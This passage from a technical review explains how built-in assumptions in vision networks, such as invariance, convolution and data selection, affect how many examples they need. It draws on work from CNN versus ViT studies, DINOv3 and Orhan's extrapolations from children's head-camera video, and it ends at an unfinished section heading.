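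(σ² × V / n)^(s / (s + d/2))

where σ² is the amount of noise in the training values. V is the volume of the space of possible inputs after one merges all versions of an input that must get the same answer, and d is the dimension of that merged space.

With a finite group of transformations, such as a fixed set of shifts, merging divides V by the number of transformations in the group. With 784 shifts, this has the same effect on the formula as multiplying n by 784, so each image counts as 784. With a continuous group, such as rotation through any angle, merging also lowers d, which raises the exponent. Tahmasebi and Jegelka give the example of a cloud of points in three dimensions whose label stays the same when the whole cloud moves or turns. Merging removes three dimensions for movement and three for rotation, so a cloud of m points has 3m − 6 dimensions instead of 3m. With four points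 and s = 7, the exponent rises from 0.54 to 0.70.

In a cyclic shift of a picture, pixels that leave one edge come back at the opposite edge. A 28-by-28 picture has 28 × 28 = 784 such shifts, so a model built to treat them all as the same picture learns as much from 1,000 pictures as it otherwise would from 784,000. The gain in accuracy depends on the learning curve. If error is proportional to n^−a for n training pictures, multiplying the data by 784 divides the error by 28 when a is 0.5, by 5.3 when a is 0.25 and by only 1.9 when a is 0.1.

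Real images give less than this, for several reasons:

- Real objects don't wrap around. An object 20 pixels wide and high fits whole into a 28-by-28 frame in only 9 × 9 = 81 positions. Moving the camera also brings new background into view, and an object can move while its background stays still, which is not a shift of the whole picture.
- People tend to centre what they photograph. Knowing how to handle a cup in the corner saves nothing if neither the training images nor the test images show one there.
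- The full factor needs a large sample. Bietti, Venturi and Bruna (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*, showed that the gain approaches the size of the group only as the number of examples grows. With few examples, a kernel method learns only the coarse features of a rule, and among those the assumption rules out a smaller share of the alternatives.

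Bietti and colleagues also showed that invariance to a finite group does not change the exponent in the rate at which error falls with the number of images, n. If the only other assumption is that the answer changes gradually, the error falls as n^(−2/(d+1)). For d = 784, halving the error would take about 10^118 times as many images, with or without the 784-fold saving.

A CNN makes a further assumption that does change the exponent. Its filters are small, so it looks for rules that depend on small patches of the picture. In *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios*, Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart (2021) let one model produce the labels and a second model learn from them. When the second model's filters were larger than the first's, the exponent depended on the second model's filter size and not on the input size. This is partly because a patch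 of 3 by 3 pixels has nine axes, so halving the distance to the nearest known patch takes 2^9 = 512 times as many patches, whatever the size of the picture. Whether the models also treated all positions alike made no difference to the exponent. The derivation uses heuristic methods from physics and covers kernel versions of simple CNNs, so it explains the direction of the effect better than its size in a modern network.

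*Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025) derives an exponent of the same form, 2s/(2s + 1/β). β measures how quickly the variation in the data falls off from its strongest direction to its weakest, and 1/β replaces the dimension in Tahmasebi and Jegelka's exponent. On this account, an exponent measured on photographs reflects how many directions of variation a network still has to handle, given its design and its data.

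### A convolutional and a fully connected network on the same task

These results concern kernel methods, but *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) proved a gap in the number of examples needed by networks trained in the usual way. A wide enough fully connected network can imitate any CNN by setting some weights to zero and others equal, so the gap must come from which solutions training finds, not from what the network can compute.

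Their proof uses a symmetry of training. A fully connected network usually starts from random weights drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and neither this distribution nor gradient descent favours any direction in the space of pictures. Suppose someone replaced the 784 pixel values in every training and test picture with the same 784 mixtures of them, as when one rotates the axes of a graph. The network's predictions would be just as good. So it makes no use of the fact that its inputs are pixels, and it can learn a task from a given number of examples only if it could learn every rotated version of that task from the same number.

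Their warm-up example shows how this increases the number of examples needed. Each input has d numbers, all zero except one, which is +1 or −1, and the label is the sign of that number. Because of the symmetry, a fully connected network's answer can depend only on how much the new input overlaps with each old one. If the network was trained on fewer than d/2 examples, then at least half the time the new input's non-zero number is in a position where every training input had a zero. All the overlaps are then zero, and the network can only guess. With 784 pixels, it still gets at least a quarter of its answers wrong after 391 examples.

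In the main task, the inputs are random Gaussian numbers, and the label is whether the squares of the first half add up to more than the squares of the second half. A fully connected network needs a number of examples that grows at least as fast as d², while a two-layer CNN needs a constant number for a given accuracy, however large d is. The theorem doesn't specify the constants, but a related result for predicting values does. Its target is a weighted sum of the squared inputs, with unknown weights. To reduce the error to a tenth of that from always predicting zero when d is 784, a network with the symmetry needs at least about 278,000 examples, while a CNN needs at most 784. A rule with one weight per squared pixel has 784 unknowns. A learner with no built-in information about which axes are the pixels must also consider products of different pixels, and a general rule that includes them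 has 307,720 unknowns.

The theorem requires Gaussian starting weights and plain gradient descent, with or without momentum and a penalty on large weights. It doesn't apply to a ViT, which processes every patch with the same weights, or to Adam, a popular training method that adjusts the step size for each weight separately and so breaks the symmetry. For Adam, Li and colleagues proved a smaller gap. To tell two adjacent white pixels from two with a gap between them, a fully connected network needs at least d/10 examples to get its error down to a quarter. With 784 pixels that is 79 examples, while seven are enough for a CNN to make no errors, with 95% confidence. The CNN's figures assume that the learner finds the filter that best fits the examples. The inputs are also random numbers and the tasks suit a CNN, although the CNNs still had a clear lead when the researchers used CIFAR-10 photographs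 and asked which of two colour channels was stronger.

*Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* (Lahoti, Karp and colleagues, 2024) uses a task closer to vision, in which a telltale pattern can appear in any one of k patches of d numbers each. It separates the two assumptions in a CNN by adding a locally connected network, which has small filters but learns different ones for each position. A CNN needs on the order of k + d examples, a locally connected network at least on the order of k × d, and a fully connected network at least on the order of k² × d. For a 28-by-28 picture cut into 49 patches of 16 pixels, these come to 65, 784 and 38,416, ignoring constant factors. By the same count, about 3,200 examples are enough for the locally connected network, so small filters and shared filters each reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of at least 12.

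### The cost of a wrong assumption

An assumption saves data by ruling out solutions, but it can also rule out the right one. For a learner that predicts from a weighted sum of pixels, *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry* (2025) gives the error as proportional to σ² × m/n, where σ² is the noise variance, m is the number of independent weights and n is the number of training examples. An image with 784 pixels has 784 independent weights. If the learner must give the same answer for all 784 cyclic shifts of the image, every pixel must carry the same weight, so m falls to 1 and the learner needs 784 times less data. But it can then measure only the image's total brightness, which is not enough to tell cups from shoes. CNNs avoid this by applying filters before they pool, so they can respond to the arrangement of nearby pixels while ignoring where it occurs.

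Digits give a milder case. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (2023) sorts built-in symmetries by whether they agree with the task, and notes that a single task can contain both kinds. Suppose a network must give the same answer when a digit is turned upside down. This suits 0, and it does no obvious harm to 4, because an upside-down 4 is not a digit. But an upside-down 6 is a 9, so the network must give both the same label. If all ten digits are equally common and the two shapes match exactly, the network misreads half of all 6s and 9s combined, which is 10% of all digits. More training data cannot remove this error. *Approximately Equivariant Networks for Imperfectly Symmetric Dynamics* (2022) states more generally that a model with an exact symmetry makes errors at least in proportion to how far the true rule departs from that symmetry.

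One can put the saving and the cost into the same formula. Let g be the factor by which the assumption multiplies the data and B the floor it creates:

error ≈ B + A × (g × n)^(−a)

If a = 0.5 and A = 10, a network without the assumption gets 50% of digits wrong after 400 images and 10% wrong after 10,000. The upside-down assumption covers two orientations, so g = 2, and B = 0.10. A network with the assumption gets 45% wrong after 400 images and 17% wrong after 10,000. The two networks do equally well at about 860 images. The best set of assumptions therefore depends on how much data the learner will get. A slightly wrong assumption can help an animal that must recognise things early in life but hurt a network with billions of photographs.

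*How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2022) measured such a trade-off in practice. The researchers trained ResNets on subsets of a collection of small photographs, with and without data augmentation, and calculated how many extra photographs would make up for the lack of augmentation. With 50,000 real photographs, a strong recipe that combines flips and crops with one of 14 random changes to colour or geometry was worth about 100,000 extra ones. Its value fell quickly as the number of real photographs grew, because many of the altered pictures look unlike anything in the collection. Mirror-image flips were worth less at first but matched the photographs better. The fitted curve shows them still helping at 350,000 images, but this is an extrapolation, since the collection holds only about 200,000.

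But augmentation does more than teach invariance. Geiping and colleagues also tested networks designed to always give the same answer for an image and its mirror image. With small and medium training sets, these networks did worse than ordinary networks trained on flipped copies, and they caught up only as the training set grew. Random crops also helped on a task whose test images were rotated but never cropped. The researchers attribute part of the benefit to the extra randomness in training, which steers the network toward solutions that keep working when its weights change slightly.

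A designer can also make an assumption approximate, so that the network prefers symmetric solutions but can depart from them when the data require it. Such a network can avoid the error floor that an exact symmetry imposes, and in simple cases it gives up little of the saving in examples. For the weighted sum of pixels, *Achieving Approximate Symmetry* shows that averaging over a well-chosen subset of the transformations gives the full benefit up to a constant factor. The size of that subset grows only with the logarithm of the number of transformations. For 784 transformations, the natural logarithm is about 6.7.

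## Assumptions built into vision networks

Each of the invariance theorems concerns one exact property, such as giving the same output when an image is shifted. Engineers also build many looser assumptions into working vision systems through the network's design, their choice of training images, how they alter those images, and the error they train the network to reduce. Researchers estimate how much an assumption helps by removing it and retraining the network.

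### Filters, pooling, patches and position codes

Small filters build in the assumption that nearby pixels are more closely related than distant ones. Sharing the filters across the image adds the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A vision transformer (ViT) drops most of both. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced this network in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) and described the assumptions that remain. Each layer still applies the same weights to every patch. The network uses the image's two-dimensional layout only when cutting it into patches and when stretching the position codes (the numbers that mark each patch's place) to fit a larger image. The codes initially contain no information about which patches are neighbours, but by the end of training, nearby patches have similar codes, and the image's rows and columns are visible in them.

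Without position codes, a ViT would give the same answer if someone shuffled the image patches. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained one this way and fitted a readout on five labelled photographs per ImageNet category. Its accuracy was 61.4%, against 64.2% with the usual codes. Codes that specified row and column from the start gave 64.0%, so building in the two-dimensional layout did not improve accuracy. Accuracy probably falls so little without the codes because the pixels inside each 16-by-16 patch keep their order, and a patch of that size can show a whole eye.

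Dividing an image into patches is also an assumption, because the network compresses each patch in a single step. After pretraining on about 300 million images, a mid-sized ViT with 16-pixel patches reached 84.2% accuracy on ImageNet, and the same network with 32-pixel patches reached 80.7%. Smaller patches require more computation, however, because halving the side length gives four times as many patches and sixteen times as many pairs to compare.

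Pooling builds in the assumption that small shifts don't matter, but the usual method only partly achieves this. Suppose a row of a filter's map is 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, and the network keeps the larger value of each pair. The result is 0, 1, 0, 1. If the picture moves one pixel to the right (and the last value wraps round to the front), the row becomes 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, and the result is 1, 1, 1, 1, which has no stripes. Engineers call this aliasing. The shrunken map has too few positions to represent fine detail, so the detail turns into a false coarse pattern. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, traced much of CNNs' inconsistency under small shifts to the layers that shrink the maps and to those that set negative values to zero. In ViTs, the largest single source was the step that cuts the image into patches.

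Many CNNs also average each final map over the whole image before they score the categories. The original ViT instead adds one extra list of numbers, which collects information from the patches and is used to score the categories. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues first tried averaging in a ViT, it did very badly. The cause was the learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment), and with a suitable rate for each, the two methods worked equally well. In any removal experiment, a component can look essential only because the other settings were chosen to suit it.

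### The Vision Transformer study of 2020

Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained their networks on three labelled collections: ImageNet (1.3 million images), the larger ImageNet-21k (14 million) and JFT, a private Google collection of 303 million. They then fine-tuned the networks on ImageNet, meaning they continued training all the weights on the new task.

ViTs trained on ImageNet alone were a few percentage points less accurate than CNNs of comparable size. A ViT with 307 million weights did worse than one with 86 million, at 76.5% against 77.9%. With pretraining on 14 million images, the larger network led 85.2% to 84.0%, and with 303 million it led 87.1% to 84.2%. The largest ViT reached 88.6% with some further refinements. A CNN pretrained on the same 303 million labelled images reached 87.5%, using about four times as much computing as the largest ViT. Another CNN, which used the JFT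 images without their labels, reached 88.5% with about five times as much.

To find how much data a ViT needs to outperform a ResNet, the researchers also trained on random subsets of JFT. A ViT that ran slightly faster than a standard ResNet performed much worse than it with 9 million images and better with 90 million or more. They concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias". But they used the same training settings for every subset and left out the extra measures against memorisation that a ViT needs most when images are few. The crossover between 9 and 90 million images therefore depends as much on how they trained the networks as on the two designs.

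### The gap closes from both sides

Within months of the original ViT study, *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (Touvron, Cord and colleagues, 2020) showed how much the training recipe mattered. The 86-million-weight ViT, trained on ImageNet alone, scored 83.1%, compared with the 77.9% reported in the original study at the same image resolution.

Most of the change was heavier data augmentation. The program altered the colours and geometry of each photograph at random, erased rectangles from it, blended it with another photograph, or pasted in a piece of one. At the lower resolution used for the main training run, the full recipe reached 81.8% accuracy, which fell to 75.8% without the blending and pasting. The researchers had removed assumptions from the network, but each of these alterations put another into the training data, for instance that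 a dog remains a dog when its colours change.

Touvron and colleagues also used distillation, in which an already trained network (the teacher) supplies labels for a new one (the student). Half of the student's training error was measured against the true label and half against the teacher's answer. With a ViT teacher that scored 81.8%, the student reached 81.9%. With a CNN teacher that scored 80.0%, it reached 82.7%. The gain does not seem to come from the teacher correcting bad labels, such as when a random crop cuts the cat out of a picture labelled "cat". A ViT teacher would correct those labels too, and its student gained almost nothing. Touvron and colleagues think the student probably inherits the CNN's built-in assumptions, though they call this difficult to establish formally. Consistent with this, the distilled student disagreed with a CNN on 10.2% of test images, compared with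 13.3% for an undistilled ViT.

With the strongest CNN as teacher and a longer training run, the student reached 85.2%, one percentage point more than the same design had achieved after training on 303 million images. This approach required many passes over the same images. On CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000 training images, Touvron and colleagues made up to 7,200 passes, or 360 million image presentations, to get a ViT to 97.5%, while a CNN reached 98.0%.

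Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) found in *How to train your ViT?* that well-chosen augmentation, combined with measures that discourage memorising, helped about as much as training on ten times as many images, and needed roughly the same amount of computing. The benefit depended on the balance between the number of images and the amount of computing. With 1.3 million images, almost every form of augmentation helped. With 13 million images and no extra computing, every form hurt all but the largest network. With about 3,000 pet photographs, no recipe brought a ViT trained from random weights close to the performance of one pretrained on a large collection.

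CNNs also improved when trained on large datasets. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) introduced ConvNeXt, which matched or beat transformers of similar size after pretraining on the larger version of ImageNet. *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith, Brock and colleagues, 2023) reported 90.4% accuracy on ImageNet for a CNN pretrained on about 4 billion labelled images. The best ViTs, pretrained on 3 billion images from an earlier version of the same collection, had reached between 90.2% and 90.5% with similar or more computing. Smith and colleagues see no strong evidence that pretrained ViTs beat pretrained CNNs in a fair comparison.

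Between these extremes, the assumption can still reduce how much training data a network needs. *CoAtNet* (2021), which combines convolution with attention, scored 88.56% after pretraining on the larger ImageNet. The largest ViT of 2020 needed 23 times as many images to score 88.55%. Part of that difference comes from a year's progress in training methods, so the factor of 23 is an upper estimate of what convolution contributed.

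### Small collections in 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments still find CNNs ahead of ViTs when images are scarce and the network starts from random weights. Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this with synthetic animal faces in *Beyond the Loss Curve*. Their generator can compute the exact probability of each category for every image, so they could subtract the error that no classifier could avoid. As the training set grew from 100 to 40,000 images, the avoidable error of a small ResNet fell from 0.160 to 0.026, while that of a ViT started lower, at 0.131, but stalled at 0.117.

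In the same paper, the result is much weaker when a larger ResNet is compared with the ViT. Power laws fitted to the two networks had exponents of 0.039 for the ResNet and 0.032 for the ViT, too close to tell apart. An exponent of 0.039 would cut the error by only a fifth over a 400-fold increase in images, whereas the small ResNet's error fell sixfold. The two networks' accuracies were also close, at 97.7% for the ResNet and 97.0% for the ViT with 50,000 synthetic images.

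Other work restores the missing assumptions. *IBiT* (2025) adds learned masks that let a ViT imitate a CNN's locality, and reports significantly higher accuracy on small datasets without a teacher network. *Grid-Preserving Knowledge Distillation* (2026) trains a ViT on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with a CNN as teacher. The ViT's patches then draw on each other over distances similar to those in a ViT pretrained on all of ImageNet. For aerial photographs, which have no natural top or bottom, Ông and Bökman (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)*, built rotation and mirror symmetry into ViTs. Their preliminary results on deliberately small training sets show that this can raise accuracy with the same number of weights.

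A ViT pretrained on other data can outperform a CNN even when data for the task is scarce. *Effect of Patch Size on Fine-Tuning Vision Transformers* (2026) fine-tuned ViTs on medical images, using patches of one, two and four pixels. The ViTs beat CNNs on all seven two-dimensional datasets, but a CNN with three-dimensional filters did clearly better on scans of synapses. The CNN scores came from an older benchmark study, so some of the ViTs' lead may be due to better training methods.

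### Invariance learned from data

If a ViT can match a CNN, it may have learned from data what the CNN's designers built in. Shift invariance and shift equivariance are easy to confuse. A network is invariant to shifts if its output stays the same when the picture moves, and equivariant if its output moves with the picture, as a filter's feature map does. Naming an object calls for invariance, while outlining it calls for equivariance.

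Gruver and colleagues measured how far the outputs of hundreds of pretrained networks depart from exact shift equivariance when a picture moves by a tiny fraction of a pixel. Larger and more accurate networks came closer to exact equivariance whatever their design, and ViTs often came closer than CNNs. So equivariant filters do not make a whole CNN exactly equivariant, and a ViT can learn a good approximation from images and augmentation. The measure only covers tiny movements, however, so it is weak evidence about how networks respond when an object moves across half the picture.

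Networks acquire different properties depending on how engineers train them. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) compared several kinds of augmentation. Random crops and a random mixture of colour and geometric changes both raised shift equivariance in the middle and later layers. Pasting in pieces of other images lowered it in the middle layers, and the other kinds had no significant effect. Closer inspection showed that the networks had learned only invariance, meaning that their features ignored position instead of tracking it. By contrast, *SEIS* (2026) found that augmentation of a network that had to outline objects mainly strengthened equivariance in the layers that rebuild the spatial map, where the task requires it.

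*What DINO saw* (2026) shows which transformations a large self-supervised ViT, Meta's DINOv2, has learned to handle. The researchers shifted or rotated a photograph, computed the network's features and undid the movement on the feature map. They then applied a readout that marks out objects and scored the overlap between the marked and correct regions, with 1 for a perfect match. The score was 0.762 for unaltered photographs and 0.760 for shifted ones, but 0.476 for photographs turned upside down and 0.456 for those rotated by 90 degrees. The network's abilities reflect its training photographs, which show objects at many positions but mostly the right way up. Shifting barely lowered the score partly because the readout had enough labelled examples to learn to ignore the features' remaining dependence on position. The researchers expect problems where labels are few.

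Outside ordinary photographs, building a symmetry into a network can still work better than having the network learn it. *Equivariance versus Augmentation for Spherical Images* (2022) trained ordinary networks on digits projected onto a sphere and rotated at random. Their performance levelled off at around 240,000 examples, and even with 1.2 million they did worse than networks with rotational symmetry built in. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers to predict the motion of rigid bodies. With augmentation and enough training passes, ordinary transformers could learn from as few examples as transformers with the symmetries built in, but they were less accurate at every computing budget. These symmetries hold exactly in physics, so a network loses nothing by assuming them.

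### What DINOv3 assumes without labels

Training on labels assumes that each image belongs to one category and that every other difference between images can be ignored. Self-supervised learning removes the labels but needs another way to decide which differences matter. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a ViT with 6.7 billion weights, one of the largest of its kind, on images alone.

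For each photograph, the program cuts out two large crops and eight small ones. It keeps two copies of the network. The student learns by adjusting its weights, while the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, and the teacher processes only the large crops. The error has three parts:

- The student's summary of one crop should match the teacher's summary of a different large crop of the same photograph.
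- The program hides some patches of the student's large crops, and the student's output for these should match what the teacher computes from the visible originals.
- A small penalty applies when the summaries of different photographs bunch together.

Crop matching suits a picture of one dog better than a picture of a crowded kitchen, where two crops may show different things.

The designers had to add a further assumption during the project. As training went on, the network got steadily better at naming objects, but after about 200,000 steps it got worse at outlining them. The features of a patch had come to resemble those of unrelated patches elsewhere in the picture. Siméoni and colleagues corrected this by adding a fourth term to the training objective, called Gram anchoring, which keeps the pattern of similarities between patches close to that of an earlier snapshot of the network. The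 outlines improved within 10,000 steps. A ViT's design leaves out the assumption that features should reflect what is nearby, and the new term restored some of it.

The DINOv3 researchers started with about 17 billion public Instagram posts that had already passed the platform's moderation. Using features from DINOv2, the previous model, they grouped the images at five levels of detail, from 200 million small clusters to 25,000 broad ones. They then sampled evenly across the clusters, so that common subjects would not crowd out rare ones, and kept 1.689 billion images. They also added images that resembled those in selected existing datasets, and several public collections, including ImageNet.

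Their comparison of training sets shows how much the selection helped. Each network trained for 200,000 steps, a fifth of the full schedule. All scores are percentages.

| Training images | ImageNet | ObjectNet (unusual views) | iNaturalist (species) | Paris landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unselected pool | 84.8 | 70.3 | 70.1 | 63.3 |
| Even sampling across clusters | 85.4 | 72.3 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
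| Images resembling chosen datasets | 86.7 | 70.7 | 86.0 | 82.7 |
| Full mixture | 87.2 | 72.8 | 87.0 | 85.9 |

Selecting the training images added 2.4 points on ImageNet, but 17 on species and 23 on landmarks, where the important images are rare in an ordinary feed. Training also favoured ImageNet, with one batch in ten containing only its photographs. Over a million steps with 4,096 images per batch, each ImageNet photograph appeared about 320 times, and each of the other images roughly twice. People originally picked the ImageNet photographs because each showed one of 1,000 named things, so their judgement about what is worth looking at still affects training even though the labels are no longer used.

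Some of the network's weaknesses follow from the same choices. On a test of images grouped by income, it scored 90.9% for the richest group and 69.6% for the poorest. It was also less accurate than a network trained on captioned images at telling traffic signs apart (87.5% against 94.8%), and it did worse on logos. Siméoni and colleagues attribute this to the lack of text in its training, which makes it harder to connect letter shapes with their meaning.

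### The Bitter Lesson and the reply to it

Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) gives the best-known argument against building knowledge into machines. Sutton argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision began by encoding their own understanding of the problem, which helped at first but later held them back, and that general methods that improve with more computing, chiefly search and learning, eventually outperformed theirs. Because computing keeps getting cheaper, the advantage of general methods grows each year. Geirhos (2022), in *Do machines see like humans?*, applied the argument to vision with a comparison to flight. Inventors who copied feathers and flapping wings failed, and aeroplanes succeeded once engineers understood the forces involved.

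The usual reply is that the lesson holds only where data are plentiful. *X-Distill* (2026), a paper on robot learning, makes this argument about specialised fields such as medical diagnosis and factory quality control, where CNNs remain popular because large labelled datasets often don't exist.

The evidence supports part of Sutton's argument. Smith and colleagues say that their CNN "reinforces the bitter lesson", because computing and data mattered more than the choice between two sensible designs. But shared local filters neither helped nor hurt at 4 billion images, which contradicts a stronger reading in which built-in assumptions eventually become a handicap. Sutton doesn't claim that convolution becomes a handicap, and he counts it among the few ideas that successful networks had kept. The aeroplane is also a doubtful example, because engineers build knowledge of the problem, in this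 case aerodynamics, into the shape of the wing.

The reply holds up for networks that start from random weights, but "plentiful" is hard to define. Augmentation can replace a tenfold increase in images, given more computing, and pretraining on other images can make 3,000 pet photographs enough. A more serious problem is that both sides look mainly at the network's design. Meta had 17 billion images, more than it could use, and still gained by choosing among them. In the comparison by Siméoni and colleagues, DINOv2, with 1.1 billion weights and selected images, averaged 92.6% on twelve recognition tasks. Web-DINO, which used the same basic method with 7 billion weights but without that selection, averaged 90.2%. Selecting the images helped more here than using six times as many weights. A defender of Sutton could answer that much of the selection was automatic, and sampling evenly across clusters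 does account for nearly all of the gain on landmarks, but the gain on ImageNet came mostly from images that people had singled out.

The argument also concerns how well a system performs, which is separate from how closely it resembles human vision. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* reports that as networks have become more accurate on ImageNet, the image regions they rely on have drifted away from those that people use. Linsley and Serre partly reversed this drift by collecting people's markings of the important regions on about a quarter of ImageNet and adding them to the training objective. The markings supplied information useful for modeling human vision that more images of the usual kind had not.

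It is unclear which side of the crossover a child's experience falls on. Huber and colleagues estimate that a five-year-old has seen between 4 million and 254 million images, and the crossover in the 2020 study lay between 9 and 90 million. At the lowest estimate, shared local filters would be a clear advantage, but at the highest, a ViT would do better without them. The crossover also changes with the training recipe, and it was measured using labelled photographs of separate objects, which differ greatly from what a child sees.

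## Training networks on what children and newborn animals see

A more direct way to compare people and networks is to give a network the input that a child gets. Since about 2020, researchers have trained networks on video from small head cameras that children or adults wear for part of the day. Most of these networks learn without labels and have few built-in assumptions. If they learned to recognise objects as well as a child does from a childhood's worth of video, a child's experience would be enough to learn object recognition without strong built-in assumptions. If they fell far short, the difference would have to lie in what the child starts with, how it learns, or things that a camera does not record, such as touch.

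The recordings are still short. SAYCam has about 500 hours from three children, who wore the camera for one or two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. BabyView has 868 hours from 34 children aged from about 5 months to 5 years. Ego4D has 3,670 hours, but the 923 people who recorded it were adults. Huber and colleagues estimate that a five-year-old has been awake for about 27,600 hours. All of SAYCam amounts to less than 2% of that, so researchers have to extrapolate.

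### Extrapolating from 1,301 hours

Orhan (2021), in *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need*, estimated how much video a network would need to match people on ImageNet. The training set combined SAYCam with about 640 hours of films, included because people watch many of them, and about 160 hours of head-camera video from adults. At five frames a second, the 1,301 hours of video gave 23 million images.

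Orhan trained CNNs on these images in two ways. The first was temporal classification, in which a program cut the video into 16,279 episodes of just under five minutes and the network learned to tell which episode a frame came from. This requires the network to learn what stays the same while the camera moves around a scene. The second was DINO, a forerunner of DINOv3, which treats each frame as a separate photograph, ignoring their order.

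Orhan set human level on ImageNet at 90% top-5 accuracy, meaning that the right category is among the five best guesses for 90% of the test pictures. This was based on two trained people who had taken the test with 13 labelled pictures of each category to study, and whose top-5 error rates were 5.1% and 12.0%. After the video training, the networks also received 13 labelled pictures of each category, 13,000 in all. They reached 42.6% top-5 accuracy with temporal classification and 43.7% with DINO.

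Orhan then repeated the training on 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the video. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of hours, and Orhan extended the line to 90%. The table gives the length of video that would be needed to reach that accuracy, if it ran day and night.

| Labelled pictures used after the video training | Temporal classification | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| About 1% of ImageNet, as for the people | 0.9 million years | 1.4 billion years |
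| 2% of ImageNet | 6,400 years | 2.3 million years |
| All of ImageNet, to fit a readout only | 3.9 years | 1,000 years |

The estimates vary so much partly because the line rises slowly and has to be extended a long way. With 1% of the labels, temporal classification was 47.4 points short of 90%. If accuracy rises by 7 points with each tenfold increase in video, closing the gap takes 47.4 ÷ 7 ≈ 6.8 tenfold increases, or about 5.9 million times as much video. Since 1,301 hours is 0.15 years, this comes to about 0.9 million years. If accuracy rises by 8 points instead, the estimate falls to about 125,000 years, a seventh as long.

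The error may also follow a power law, as learning curves usually do, rather than a straight line. In that case, the fall from 64.4% to 57.4% with ten times the video implies an exponent of 0.05, and reaching 10% error would take about 15 tenfold increases in video instead of about 7.

The number of labels matters even more. Going from 1% to 2% of ImageNet's labels cut the two estimates by factors of about 140 and 600. Orhan points out that the people in the comparison had seen and named many of these things before the test, which puts the networks at a disadvantage in the 1% condition. The four-year estimate favors the networks instead, because it uses about a hundred times as many labels as the people had available to study. Other choices probably made the estimates too low. Half of the video came from films, which are more varied than anyone's daily life, and the people who made the recordings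 together saw more than any one person would.

Orhan described two ways to explain so large a gap. People who think humans learn most of what they know can argue that a child also moves, touches and hears, which video leaves out. They then have to show that this extra input contains enough information to close the gap. People who give more credit to evolution can argue that the networks lack the right built-in assumptions, but they have to show that adding them would help enough.

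### Scaling the network along with the video

Two years later, in *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity*, Orhan (2023) estimated 2.3 years. The 2021 networks were small and used small images. The larger of them had about 88 million weights, while Orhan estimates that the human brain has about 100 trillion connections for vision. A typical ImageNet picture has about 80,000 pixels, while the retina has about six million colour-sensitive cells.

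The new experiment added Ego4D, which brought the total to 4,971 hours of video. Orhan trained six versions of a ViT, with 22 million to 633 million weights and images 224 to 476 pixels across, on each of 13 sets of video that ranged from half an hour to the full collection. All 78 networks were masked autoencoders, which learned to fill in the missing pixels after the program hid 80% of the patches in each frame.

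The largest network reached 59.8% top-5 accuracy with 1% of ImageNet's labels and 71.4% with 2%. To project further, Orhan fitted one formula to all 78 results:

accuracy = (a₁ log n + b₁) × (a₂ log d + b₂) × (a₃ log r + b₃)

Here n is the amount of video, d the number of weights and r the number of pixels in an image. The other six letters are constants chosen to fit the results. Each bracket is linear in the logarithm of one quantity. Because the formula multiplies the brackets, a larger network with higher-resolution images gains more from each extra hour of video. Doubling all three quantities is projected to raise the accuracy with 1% of the labels from 59.8% to 71.8%, a factor of 1.2. If each bracket contributed equally to the increase, doubling the video alone would add less than four points.

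Quadrupling all three gives the 2.3-year projection, with about 20,000 hours of video, 2.5 billion weights and images 952 pixels across. At ten waking hours a day, 20,000 hours is about five and a half years of life. The projected accuracy is 93.6% with 2% of the labels, but only 83.5% with the 1% that the people had. By the same formula, reaching 90% with 1% of the labels would take roughly another 1.5-fold increase in all three, or about 3.4 years of video.

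The two studies agree on the effect of video alone. When Orhan kept the network and the images small in the 2023 data and let only the amount of video grow, the estimate was again between 1 million and 100 million years. The shorter estimate depends on the network and the images growing as well. It also extrapolates less, going four times beyond the data in each of three directions, whereas the 2021 estimate went millions of times beyond in one. But the formula sets no upper limit on accuracy. With 2% of the labels, one more doubling would take the projected accuracy past 100%, so the formula must fail not far beyond the range of interest.

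Matching human accuracy on altered images would take much larger increases. People average 72.3% on Orhan's collection of distorted and stylised pictures. A network with a 25-fold increase in all three quantities, including 14.2 years of video and 15.8 billion weights, is projected to score 70.6% if it also gets 2% of ImageNet's labels. If it instead gets only the practice pictures that people saw before the test, its projected score is 45.0%.

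*HVM-1* (Orhan, 2024) used the same 4,971 hours of video but trained networks on clips of about four seconds instead of single frames. The networks had to fill in the 90 to 95% of the picture that was hidden. With about 25 labelled pictures per category, they beat networks of the same design trained on still frames from the same recordings, both on ImageNet and on altered images. This suggests that the 2023 projection may be too pessimistic, though Orhan notes that the two sets of networks also differed in smaller training details. The study did not test the projection directly, which would require training a network of the projected size on 20,000 hours of video.

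The same study compared head-camera video with 1,330 hours of short YouTube clips. At equal image size, the network trained on the clips did slightly better, although it had about a quarter as many hours of video. Clips that people chose to upload contain more variety per hour than ordinary life does, and variety seems to help on these tests.

### One child's recordings

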